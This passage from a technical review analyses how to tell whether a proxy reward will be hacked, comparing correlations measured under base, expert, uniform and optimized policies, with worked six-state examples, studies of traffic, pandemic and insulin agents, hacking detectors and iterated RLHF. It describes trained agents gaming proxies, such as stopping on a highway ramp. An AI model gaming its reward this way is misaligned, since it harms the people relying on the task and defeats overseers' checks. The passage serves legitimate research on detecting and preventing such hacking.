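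### Starting from a near-optimal policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result that applies when the base policy is itself an expert. It builds on their lower bound, L(π), for the true return that a policy π gains over its base policy, which rises with the gain in proxy return and falls with the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. L is measured in units of σT, the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. If the base policy is within ε of these units of the best possible true return, their Corollary A.1 states that

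(best possible J under T − J(π, T)) / σT ≤ ε − L(π).

A policy that stays at the base policy has L = 0. When the base policy is an expert within ε of the optimum, training that keeps L at or above zero therefore also ends within ε of the optimum. L is measured in units of σT, which is small when the expert's true reward varies little, so even a moderately negative L then means a small loss.

The corollary applies only if the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated on the expert's own state-action pairs and π never leaves those pairs. The second condition is hard to meet because experts are consistent. If a driver never brakes on an empty motorway, the data contains no examples of braking there, so the bound does not apply to any policy that does it, even if braking there is harmless.

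### Data that cover one good policy

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of past actions and rewards. Many guarantees in this field used to require data that covered every policy the learner might consider. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that covering one good policy can be enough.

They measure coverage with a number C, the smallest constant for which

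μ(s, a) ≤ C × ν(s, a) for every state-action pair,

where μ is the good policy's occupancy measure and ν is the distribution of the data. C is 1 if the data come from the good policy itself. It resembles the constant K in the EPIC bound, but K has to cover two policies, one of which is the best policy for the proxy.

Their simplest case is a single choice among many actions. One action always gives a reward of ½ and makes up most of the data. The others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the data contain only a few trials of each. Some of these are likely to have given 1 on every trial, so a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose one of them. More data does not necessarily fix this. For any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there is a problem where such a learner loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though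 at least 91% of the samples come from the best action.

A cautious learner subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward before choosing. For an action that appears n times in the data, the penalty is √(log(2m/δ)/(2n)), where m is the number of actions and δ is a small allowed probability of error. With 100 actions, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.001, an action that gave a reward of 1 on its only trial scores 1 − 2.47 = −1.47. The best action, with 910 trials, scores 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, so the cautious learner picks it. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the learner's expected loss shrinks at least as fast as √(C/N), where N is the number of samples.

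Later work has extended the principle. According to the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), cautious algorithms can perform nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for data that record only which of two trajectories someone preferred.

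Laidlaw and colleagues call offline learning fundamentally different from learning with a misspecified proxy. In offline learning, the recorded rewards are noisy samples of the true reward, and the difficulty is that some actions have too few samples. A misspecified proxy returns the same wrong value at an exploit no matter how often it is queried. Ordinary training on a proxy also isn't cautious, since it favors whatever behavior the proxy scores highly. The offline result therefore supports relying on expert data to check a proxy only if the learner avoids whatever the demonstrations don't contain.

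### Restriction of range

Even if the trained policy visits the same states as the expert, correlation is a poor way to judge the proxy there. Experts avoid bad states, so both rewards may vary little in their data. The proxy's errors are then larger relative to that variation, which lowers the correlation even though the proxy hasn't changed.

Psychologists know this problem from entrance examinations, where later grades are available only for the applicants who were admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an examination by how well it predicts merit within the selected group. An examination can separate strong applicants from weak ones very well and still rank the strong ones poorly.

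The psychologist Robert Thorndike's formula gives the size of the effect when selection is on the proxy. Suppose that over some broad distribution the correlation is r and the average true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy, with slope rσT/σP. Suppose also that the scatter around the line has the same variance everywhere, (1 − r²)σT². Now select states by their proxy reward, so that the proxy's standard deviation shrinks from σP to kσP. The line and the scatter stay as they were. The covariance becomes the slope times the new proxy variance, or rk²σPσT, and the variance of the true reward becomes (1 − r² + r²k²)σT². Dividing the covariance by the two new standard deviations gives

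r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

With r = 0.8 and k = 0.5, this is 0.4/√0.52 ≈ 0.55. With k = 0.25, it is 0.32. The proxy's typical error is the same in all these cases.

Experts choose states by something closer to the true reward rather than by the proxy. Correlation is symmetric in the two rewards, so the formula still holds if k is the ratio of the true reward's standard deviations, provided that the average proxy is a linear function of the true reward and the scatter around that line is constant.

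*A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* states that the correction assumes a linear relationship with constant scatter around the line, and that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when these assumptions fail. That observation comes from psychological testing, where nobody searches the whole range for the point furthest from the line. Optimizing a proxy is such a search, and an exploit is the kind of point that breaks both assumptions.

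The formula can shrink a correlation but never change its sign, so it doesn't fully account for the expert row of the six-state table. Both standard deviations are 0.35 times as large under the expert as under the base policy, so the formula predicts that the correlation will fall from +0.80 to +0.43. The actual correlation is −1, because a correlation over two states can only be +1 or −1 when both rewards vary, and the proxy ranks D and E in the wrong order. A policy that follows the proxy within these two states loses only one unit of true reward and still does better than the base policy. For expert data, the largest loss that the proxy's mistakes could cause is therefore more useful than the correlation.

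A designer with only expert data could try to apply the formula in reverse. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains that this requires accurate standard deviations for both the restricted sample and the full population, and that the main problem is deciding which population that is. For a job, it is everyone who applies, but for a reward function it could be all plausible states, the base policy's states or the trained policy's states. The designer therefore still has to choose a broader measurement distribution. The correction also doesn't help in the six-state example, because it leaves a correlation of −1 unchanged for any k.

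Expert data sometimes cover a wider range of rewards than random data. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) compared a learned reward's predictions with the true rewards using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on the number of pairs in the right and wrong order. The results differed greatly between expert and random trajectories, and the random ones were harder to rank correctly. A random policy never gets far with the task, so its rewards are all low and close together, while a successful demonstration runs from the start of the task to its completion, so its rewards vary more. One should check the spread of rewards in a sample before deciding whether a low correlation means the proxy is poor.

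### What demonstrations leave out

Successful demonstrations contain few failures, so they can't be used to test whether the proxy penalizes failure, even when their rewards span a wide range. In robotics, for example, researchers train reward models to estimate from video how well a robot's task is going. One common test is *value-order correlation*, the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the order of the frames. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes it only on clean, successful demonstrations and uses other measures for failed attempts. This separation is sensible because a model that just returned the frame number would get a perfect value-order correlation on every video, including those of failed attempts.

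Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, checked three recent reward models against human judgments of real robot attempts, good and bad. For pairs of attempts at the same task, they counted how often each model ranked higher the attempt that people had scored higher. Agreement was 72% to 77% on picking up and placing objects and 52% to 62% on tool use; guessing would give 50%. In one recording, a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models gave high rewards. In another, two of the models' rewards kept rising as nuts spilled beside the plate.

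Tian and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the lack of bad behaviour in robot datasets, since researchers who train robots by imitation tend to filter out failures. The harder tasks are also more difficult to judge from video, which could be another cause. But Tian and colleagues found that adding videos of real failures to one model's prompt, without retraining the model, improved its agreement with people and reduced harmful false positives.

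Artificial failures are easier to produce than real ones. One of the three models learned from successful demonstrations and altered versions of them. Tian and colleagues object that editing a success cannot reproduce what happens when a robot makes a mistake and then reacts to it. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) finds that general vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than an object in the wrong place. A model could therefore score well on a test set with many drops even if it fails to detect misplaced objects.

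### Ranked demonstrations and trajectory comparisons

Defenders of expert data can reply by adding worse demonstrations, with a ranking. T-REX, an early method of this kind from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward under which higher-ranked demonstrations have higher totals, then trains a policy on that reward. For two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the resulting policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality tested. The learned reward extrapolates from the differences between worse and better demonstrations, but the ranking alone cannot establish whether that extrapolation is still correct beyond the best demonstration.

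Rankings can also test a proxy that already exists. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's preferences between trajectories with those that the proxy's returns imply. It is a version of Kendall's tau:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

Here P is the number of pairs that the person and the proxy put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the proxy, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The calculation requires someone who can say which behaviour is better, but it doesn't require a true reward function.

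Their example uses a car with a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% risk of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the proxy ranks this gamble above staying parked. A person would presumably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a mistake about crashes lowers it no more than a mistake about comfort would.

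In their user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small gridworld in which an agent has to find food and water. They chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and a ranking of 12 trajectories with video clips, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure rather than from a person, so the preferences used to test the coefficient were less noisy than usual.

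A follow-up paper, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human preferences and a harder problem. In another 11-person study, participants tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not see it. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

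Comparing whole trajectories can reveal errors that a correlation over states can miss. *LEMUR* (2026) points out that a learned reward can correlate well with the true one state by state and still rank whole behaviours in the wrong order. Robotics researchers have started to build tests that compare whole trajectories. For example, *RynnValue* (2026) reports results on 976 trajectories from six datasets, with failed, mediocre and successful attempts at each task. Including failures also reduces the restriction of range.

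But someone still has to choose the trajectories, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that if the trajectories all come from one region of states and actions, the coefficient may miss misalignment elsewhere. Their own trajectories came from agents partly trained on different reward functions, so the sample already differed from pure expert data.

A reward model can improve a policy while reinforcing a failure that its designers had considered. *Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model built on trajectory comparisons and gives examples in which its progress estimate stays low when a robot does something plausible that violates the instruction. *CriticHack* (2026) then trained policies on this model's reward in a drawer-opening task. Success increased, but so did failures involving the wrong object, which were 9.2 percentage points more common than after training on the true reward. Over five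 training runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures.

### When the base policy imitates an expert

Measuring the correlation on expert demonstrations often gives nearly the same result as measuring it on the base policy, because many base policies are trained by imitation. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on good responses before RLHF, and robot models learn first from large collections of demonstrations. If the imitation were perfect, the base policy would have the same occupancy measure as the expert, so Corollary A.1 and the restriction of range would both apply.

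Real imitators make mistakes that experts don't, and a few mistakes can change the correlation a great deal. Suppose that in the six-state example an imitator visits D and E 47% of the time each and A, B and C 2% of the time each. The correlation over the states it visits is +0.22, compared with −1 for the expert and +0.80 for the original base policy, yet its average true return is 3.35, close to the expert's 3.5. Sampling from the imitator therefore adds some of the failures that the demonstrations lack, at no extra collection cost, at least in a simulator. These are also the failures of the policy that training will start from. The sample still misses the exploit, because neither the expert nor its imitator visits it.

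## The case for the optimized policy

A trained policy's true return depends only on the states it visits, so the proxy can be wrong in other states without lowering that return.

In the six-state example, suppose a locked door keeps the agent away from the exploit. Training on the proxy then ends in state E, where the true reward is 3, compared with 2 for the base policy. The uniform correlation is still −0.64, so someone relying on it would expect training to lead to an exploit that the agent cannot reach.

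The optimized policy also finds exploits that nobody had thought of, such as blocking the on-ramps in the traffic simulator. A designer who samples broadly has to think of such exploits to include them.

The argument can be made exact with one quantity. Let g(π) be the average of P − T over the states that policy π visits, or the amount by which the proxy overrates them. Both returns are averages over the same states, so J(π, T) = J(π, P) − g(π). For a base policy π₀ and a trained policy π, it follows that

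J(π, T) − J(π₀, T) = [J(π, P) − J(π₀, P)] − [g(π) − g(π₀)].

The gain in true return is the gain in proxy return minus the rise in overrating. In the original example, training raises the mean proxy reward from 2 to 7.4 and the overrating from 0 to 12.6, so the true return changes by 5.4 − 12.6 = −7.2. States that neither policy visits don't appear in the equation.

They matter again when π is compared with the best possible policy, π*. When π maximizes the proxy, the true return it loses relative to π* is at most g(π) − g(π*), and the second term depends on states that π may never enter. Suppose the door is still locked and state A has a true reward of 20 instead of 0. Training still ends in E and misses 17 points, and no sample from the trained policy would reveal this. So the optimized policy's state distribution is the right one for detecting harm from training, but it can't show how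 much better another policy would have been.

### Nine proxies before and after training

Pan and colleagues made an early direct comparison of the correlation before and after optimization. They wanted to test the reassuring explanation that agents only hack proxies that correlate weakly or negatively with the true reward.

Their nine proxies came from four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin, and playing Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river. They sorted the flaws into three types. A *misweighted* proxy gives the right considerations the wrong weights, an *ontological* proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, and a proxy with the wrong *scope* measures the right thing over too small an area. The table shows whether the true return fell as they trained larger models, and whether the policy's behaviour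 changed abruptly at some model size.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True return fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighted | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
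| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighted | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighted | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

For a given model size, they took two checkpoints from the same training run, one from the first 1% of training and the other with the highest proxy reward. They ran each for 30 trajectories and calculated the Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

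The correlation was lower at the trained checkpoint than at the early one. It was usually still high, except on the highway merge, where it was negative, and agents hacked the proxy anyway. The correlation was somewhat informative, since agents hacked most where it was negative and did not hack the most highly correlated proxies. But the true return could still fall when the correlation was positive.

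The experiment provides limited evidence about base policies because its early checkpoint probably behaved almost randomly. The checkpoint had either slightly less than 1% of the training or none, since the corresponding figure in the appendix labels it "randomly initialized". Nobody would choose a near-random driver as the base policy for a traffic system. The comparison shows how the correlation changes between an almost untrained policy and a trained one, not what happens to a policy that starts from human driving.

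Thirty trajectories also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If they are independent and the rewards are approximately normally distributed, an estimated correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.90. A small fall in correlation between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance, although a consistent fall across several model sizes would be harder to attribute to chance.

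### Correlation ignores shifts in the mean

A policy can hack a proxy even when the proxy and true rewards are highly correlated over the states it visits, because the correlation formula subtracts each reward's mean before comparing them. Suppose the exploit in the six-state example has two versions, one with a proxy reward of 8 and a true reward of −6, and the other with 9 and −5. If a policy divides its time equally between them, the correlation is +1 because the version with the higher proxy reward also has the higher true reward. The policy's mean true reward is −5.5, compared with 2 for the base policy.

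The same thing happens if training introduces a harm that the proxy doesn't measure and that hardly varies across the states the policy visits. If T = P − c in all of those states, with c constant, the correlation is +1 however large c is.

This may have happened with Pan and colleagues' pandemic proxy, which ignored the political damage from restrictions. Larger models learned to impose restrictions early, while there were few public signs of infection. This kept infections and the average level of restrictions low but was likely to be unpopular. If every run of such a policy does about the same political damage, the runs with fewer infections still score higher on both rewards, and the extra damage shows up only in the mean true reward.

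The variation that remains after training also comes largely from chance. A trained policy makes much the same choices in every run, but the traffic, the spread of infection or a patient's meals still differ. Unfavorable conditions can lower both rewards at once, which makes them correlate whether or not the policy's choices are good.

Pooling samples from before and after training brings the shift in the mean back into the correlation. If half of the observations come from each policy, the covariance is

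½ × (covariance before) + ½ × (covariance after) + ¼ × (change in mean proxy) × (change in mean true).

For the base policy and the policy that visits the two exploits, the pooled covariance is 0.8 + 0.125 + ¼ × 6.5 × (−7.5) ≈ −11.3. The pooled correlation is −0.85, although the two policies have correlations of +0.80 and +1 on their own. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The last term is negative whenever the proxy return rises and the true return falls, but the pooled correlation is negative only if that term outweighs the other two, so even the pooled correlation can miss a small amount of hacking.

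### Why Laidlaw and colleagues report a breakdown

These results seem to conflict with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, who report that the correlation breaks down after optimization in all five of their environments. The studies differ in several ways, the first being what "breaks down" means. Laidlaw and colleagues plot the two rewards for the state-action pairs that each policy reaches, and find that the hacking policy usually reaches pairs with high proxy reward and low true reward that the base policy hardly ever visits. This describes where the new pairs lie relative to the old ones, and the two rewards could still be highly correlated among the new pairs. Their definition of reward hacking doesn't require a low correlation among the new pairs either. It requires only that the true return fall below the base policy's, so the policy with two exploits meets it with a correlation of +1.

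The unit of observation also differs. Pan and colleagues describe a correlation computed from 30 trajectories, which most naturally means one pair of proxy and true totals per trajectory. Using trajectories instead of individual states can reverse the sign of the correlation. For example, suppose one two-step episode goes from state B to the original exploit and another goes from D to the exploit. Their proxy totals are 9 and 11 and their true totals are −4 and −2, so the correlation over episodes is +1. Over the four states visited in those same episodes, it is −0.93, because the proxy reward rises within each episode as the true reward falls. Both true totals are well below the base policy's average of 4 for two steps.

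The two studies' environments overlap, but their rewards don't always match. In Pan and colleagues' insulin task, the proxy measures the patient's health risk and the true reward is based on the expected cost of treatment, including emergency visits. Larger models reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Laidlaw and colleagues roughly reverse the roles: the true reward measures health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Swapping two rewards doesn't change their correlation over a fixed set of states, but it changes which one training maximizes, and so which states the trained policy visits. The two studies don't conflict on the merge task with velocity as the proxy, which both include, because the one negative correlation in the earlier study comes from the same kind of behaviour that Laidlaw and colleagues describe.

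The studies also trained their policies differently. Laidlaw and colleagues started their traffic, pandemic and insulin policies from the base policy, and they tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur without a penalty for moving away from the base policy. This suits a study of how to prevent hacking, but their environments are therefore not a fair sample of what optimization does. Pan and colleagues included four proxies for which larger models did not lower the true return. They also judged hacking by comparing larger models with smaller ones, so a policy that counts as hacking in their study might still have a higher true return than its own early checkpoint.

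The first two differences are enough to reconcile the findings, and the choice of environments and settings probably adds to the contrast. Computing both kinds of correlation for the same trained policies would show how much each difference contributes.

### Timing, labels and variance

The obvious practical objection is that the optimized policy exists only after training. Training in a simulator may take only a few hours, but a designer choosing between ten proxies has to train ten policies. If training takes place in the real world, a bad proxy may already have done some damage before the correlation can be measured.

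Results from a finished run may not predict the next one either. In the traffic merge, Pan and colleagues found that smaller models learned to join the highway by slightly slowing the other cars, while larger ones stopped on the ramp. States sampled from a small model's policy would not have included a blocked ramp. In another traffic experiment, letting the agent set its acceleration more precisely had a similar effect. The proxy return stayed roughly constant while the true return fell, so a designer watching only the proxy would have had no reason to measure again.

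The second objection is that computing the correlation requires true-reward labels for the states that the trained policy visits. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or a pandemic, the true reward may be observable only occasionally or never. The policy may also visit strange states for which the designer has no existing data.

But a designer who has these labels can average them to measure harm directly, which the correlation from the same labels doesn't do. In the original example, the optimized policy's true reward has a standard deviation of 2.44, so 30 independently sampled states give its mean to within about 0.9, with 95% confidence. That margin is small compared with the 7.2 drop in the mean from the base policy.

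Pan and colleagues also tried to detect hacking without labels by comparing each policy with a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable. Their three detectors ran the unknown policy, compared the actions that the two policies would take in the states it reached, and flagged large differences. The researchers tested whether the detectors could tell acceptable policies from problematic ones in five combinations of task and proxy. The score was the probability that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector scored below 60% on at least one combination. A policy can act differently because it is better, so difference alone is an unreliable sign of hacking.

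The third objection is that the rewards vary little under a nearly deterministic policy. This is the same restriction of range that affects expert data, but more severe. In the example with two exploits, changing the second one's true reward from −5 to −7 moves the correlation from +1 to −1, while the mean true reward only moves from −5.5 to −6.5. If the policy visits only one state, the correlation is undefined.

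### Measuring the error instead

Defenders of the optimized policy can answer the objection about variance by keeping its state distribution but replacing correlation with another measure. The simplest is the drop in true return from the base policy to the optimized policy, which is defined even for a deterministic policy and captures shifts in the mean.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses another measure, the average error. It defines a policy's misalignment as the mean of |P − T| over the state-action pairs the policy visits. In the six-state example, this is 0.8 for the base policy, 12.7 for the optimized policy, and 14 for the policy with two exploits. Taking absolute values stops overrating in one state from cancelling underrating in another. The mean is also an upper limit on the difference between a policy's proxy return and its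 true return.

Unlike a correlation, this number depends on the level and scale of the rewards. Adding 100 to the proxy everywhere raises the error by about 100 but leaves the best policy unchanged. This is a problem for reward models trained on human preferences, because the usual method fits only differences between scores and leaves their overall level arbitrary. Measuring the change in g from the base policy to the trained one avoids this, because any constant cancels. Both rewards must still be in the same units, so the designer has to fix the scale in some other way, such as matching the two rewards' standard deviations under the base policy.

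Labels are still needed. Singha assumes that uncertainty bounds the size of the error, and estimates uncertainty from disagreement among several value estimates and among annotators. Training then gives less weight to rewards in uncertain regions. The assumption is plausible for unfamiliar states, but it fails for an exploit that all the estimates and annotators overrate in the same way. The method also treats annotations as noisy samples of the proxy, so close agreement among them mainly shows what the proxy's value is, rather than whether that value is correct.

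### Relabelling during training

A designer can sample from the policy before training has finished. In *iterated RLHF*, developers train a language model for a while, collect new preferences on its current responses, retrain the reward model and repeat. Each round moves the reward model's data closer to the responses it will score next.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers, and its "gold" score served as the true reward. The proxies were reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy was a language model with 410 million. In every round, the gold model labelled pairs of the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

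Relabelling helped. With the first round's reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached roughly 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. When Wolf and colleagues pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy each time, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four with every design they used.

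They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because similar averages can hide differences among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most for further training. They first standardised the scores to remove differences of scale. In every round, the two distributions grew apart again once the policy moved far from the responses in the reward model's data. A distance between distributions doesn't show whether the same responses get high scores in both, so it is best used alongside the averages. Still, the result suggests that each new reward model is reliable for a while and then needs fresh labels.

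The training results in this study count against measuring only under the latest policy. Reward models trained on all the labels so far did best, partly because they had more data. But even with the amount of data held constant, a mixture of labels from all rounds did slightly better than the newest labels alone. A reward model trained without ordinary responses can presumably become worse at comparing them with the strange ones.

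How early the labels arrive also matters. Policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting had trouble recovering from overoptimisation. With the simplest version of this approach, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had new labels. Detecting overoptimisation in a policy is therefore not always enough to repair that policy, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier one.

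New labels are expensive, so several groups have tried to update the reward model without them. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reweight the existing labels to match the current policy's responses and report a more accurate reward model and a better final policy. The weights are the ratio L from earlier, and the method works only to the extent that the old data cover the current policy's responses. If the base policy in the six-state example visits the exploit 1% of the time, the chi-squared divergence to the optimized policy is about 80. A standard approximation divides the number of labels by one plus this divergence, so 1,000 old labels would be worth about 12 new ones.

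Another option is to have the reward model label new responses itself. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning, training the reward model on the policy's responses and its own scores for them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that a simple version of self-labelling improved only slightly on a fixed reward model, and attributed this to the labels coming from the original reward model. Adding information from the policy's internal states to the reward calculation gave a consistent further improvement. Self-labelling can make a reward model more consistent on the responses it now has to score, but if it already gives an exploit the highest score, its labels contain no evidence that that score is wrong.

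*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* collects new human preferences between trajectories from the policy trained on the current proxy and trajectories from a reference policy. The method uses these preferences to learn a correction to add to the proxy. Its training objective favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising the reward of the preferred one. The method then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

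Tests on traffic, pandemic, insulin and gridworld tasks show how much the reference policy matters. A competing method that compared the optimized policy's trajectories only with each other did not learn an adequate correction, even from a large set of preferences. With the same training objective, it was still less efficient in every task except traffic. This fits the example with two exploits, where comparing one exploit with the other confirms the proxy's ranking, and only a comparison with ordinary behaviour shows that both are bad. Even with a randomly initialized reference policy, the method matched or beat its competitors. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, so these results don't show how well people could judge such trajectories.

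This method's theoretical guarantee applies once the policy stops changing between rounds. By then, the preferences cover the trajectories that the new policy produces, so the designer has measured the distribution that matters. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors and that all the relevant trajectories have been compared, conditions that no real study would meet. A policy that has stopped changing under one training budget may also change again under a larger one. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training on the repaired reward did no harm, but in the insulin task it eventually lowered the true return.

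## First disagreement: where optimization moves the policy

The four measurement distributions reflect different expectations about how far and in which direction training will move the policy. For single-step decisions, such as writing one response to a prompt, a short derivation shows how these expectations are related.

### Reweighting the base policy

The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective that Zhang and colleagues study. Let π₀(x) be the base policy's probability of output x, and let β be the reciprocal of their penalty coefficient, so that a larger β now means stronger optimization. The objective for a new distribution μ is then

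E_μ[P] − (1/β) KL(μ‖π₀).

In this notation, the best distribution is

π_β(x) = π₀(x) e^(βP(x)) / Z(β),

where Z(β) is the average of e^(βP) under the base policy and makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, expand the divergence from μ to π_β:

KL(μ‖π_β) = KL(μ‖π₀) − β E_μ[P] + log Z(β).

The objective therefore equals (log Z(β) − KL(μ‖π_β))/β. Only the divergence depends on μ, and it is smallest when μ = π_β.

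This reweighting is called exponential tilting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model how developers train language models against a cheap judge, and acknowledges that real training only approximates it. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence from the base policy never falls as β rises, so β is a reasonable measure of the amount of optimization. If rewards are bounded, the fully optimized policy is the limit of the tilted policies as β grows, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes.

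### Covariance sets the rate of change

The derivative of log Z(β) is the mean proxy reward under π_β, so the derivative of log π_β(x) is P(x) − E_β[P]. An output gains probability if its proxy reward is above the current average and loses it otherwise. The mean true reward is Σ π_β(x) T(x), and hence

dE_β[T]/dβ = Σ π_β(x) (P(x) − E_β[P]) T(x) = Cov_β(P, T).

The covariance is under the current tilted distribution, not the one training started from. Adding up the changes gives

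E_β[T] − E₀[T] = ∫₀^β Cov_b(P, T) db.

The base-policy covariance is the integrand's value at zero, so it determines only the first small step. The lower bound L(π) that Laidlaw and colleagues prove also covers longer moves, but it weakens as the chi-squared divergence grows.

The first step of optimization determines the rest in one special case, when the two rewards have a joint normal distribution under the base policy. Tilting then shifts their means but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the mean true reward changes linearly with β, however large β becomes. Anyone who expects the true reward to keep rising under strong optimization because the base-policy correlation is positive is assuming something close to this case.

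The total change also has an exact formula that uses only the base policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives it:

E_β[T] − E₀[T] = Cov₀(T, e^(βP)) / Z(β).

This only partly supports measuring correlation under the base policy, because the covariance is with e^(βP) rather than P. At high β, nearly all the weight falls on the outputs with the highest proxy rewards, which may be so rare that a sample from the base policy misses them.

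### The six-state example with a rare exploit

Suppose the base policy visits the exploit 0.1% of the time and spreads the other 99.9% evenly over A to E. Tilting it by the proxy gives the following path.

| β | Share on exploit | Mean proxy | Mean true | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.99 | +1.55 | +0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 2.99 | 2.54 | +0.30 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 | 2.6% | 3.17 | 2.54 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
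| 1 | 14.8% | 4.13 | 1.66 | −4.87 | −0.82 |
| 1.5 | 61.1% | 6.33 | −2.47 | −9.23 | −0.98 |
| 2 | 92.8% | 7.70 | −5.35 | −2.52 | −0.99 |

At first, the policy moves from A, B and C towards D and E, and the true reward rises. But the exploit gains weight faster than any other state, and by β = 0.56 the two effects cancel. The mean true reward peaks there at 2.55, then falls below the base policy's 1.99 at about β = 0.92.

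Extrapolating the base-policy covariance would predict a true reward of 1.99 + 2 × 1.55 = 5.09 at β = 2. The actual value is −5.35, and no state in the environment has a true reward as high as 5.09.

Making the exploit rarer doesn't help much. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simpler case in which bad outputs have a total base probability of ε and a proxy reward higher than the good output's by γ. The bad outputs make up half of the total once

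βγ = log((1 − ε)/ε).

The right-hand side is 6.9 for an exploit with probability one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million, so an exploit a thousand times rarer takes only twice as much optimization to reach.

### Where each measurement falls on the path

The base policy's correlation of +0.76 is measured at β = 0, and it correctly indicates that optimizing the proxy raises the true reward between β = 0 and β = 0.5. The optimized policy's correlation is measured wherever training stopped. At β = 2 it is −0.99, which correctly indicates that slightly more optimization would lower the true reward further. At β = 0.5 it is positive, which doesn't show what happens at β = 1.

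The uniform distribution isn't on this path. It would be if the base policy were uniform, as with an agent that starts by choosing at random among the six states. That agent would already spend a sixth of its time on the exploit, so the first covariance would be −5.33 and the true reward would fall from the start, even though optimizing the same proxy helps a policy that starts in ordinary behaviour.

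The expert distribution is also off the optimization path, but it resembles the end of the path the policy would take if the exploit were unreachable. In that case, tilting concentrates the policy on D and E, the two states the expert visits. The true reward peaks at 3.09 near β = 1.75 and then falls towards 3, because the proxy scores E above D, which is slightly better. The expert's correlation of −1 therefore has the right sign for this last part of training, where the true reward falls by less than 0.1 in total.

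Much of the disagreement therefore depends on which path the policy follows and how far along that path training will stop. Neither is a property of the two reward functions, so choosing a better correlation cannot determine them.

### Why correlation gives only the sign

Covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the two have the same sign, but their sizes can differ greatly. In the table, the correlation strengthens from −0.82 at β = 1 to −0.99 at β = 2, while the covariance shrinks by about half. The damage slows because the policy already uses the exploit most of the time and has little variation left.

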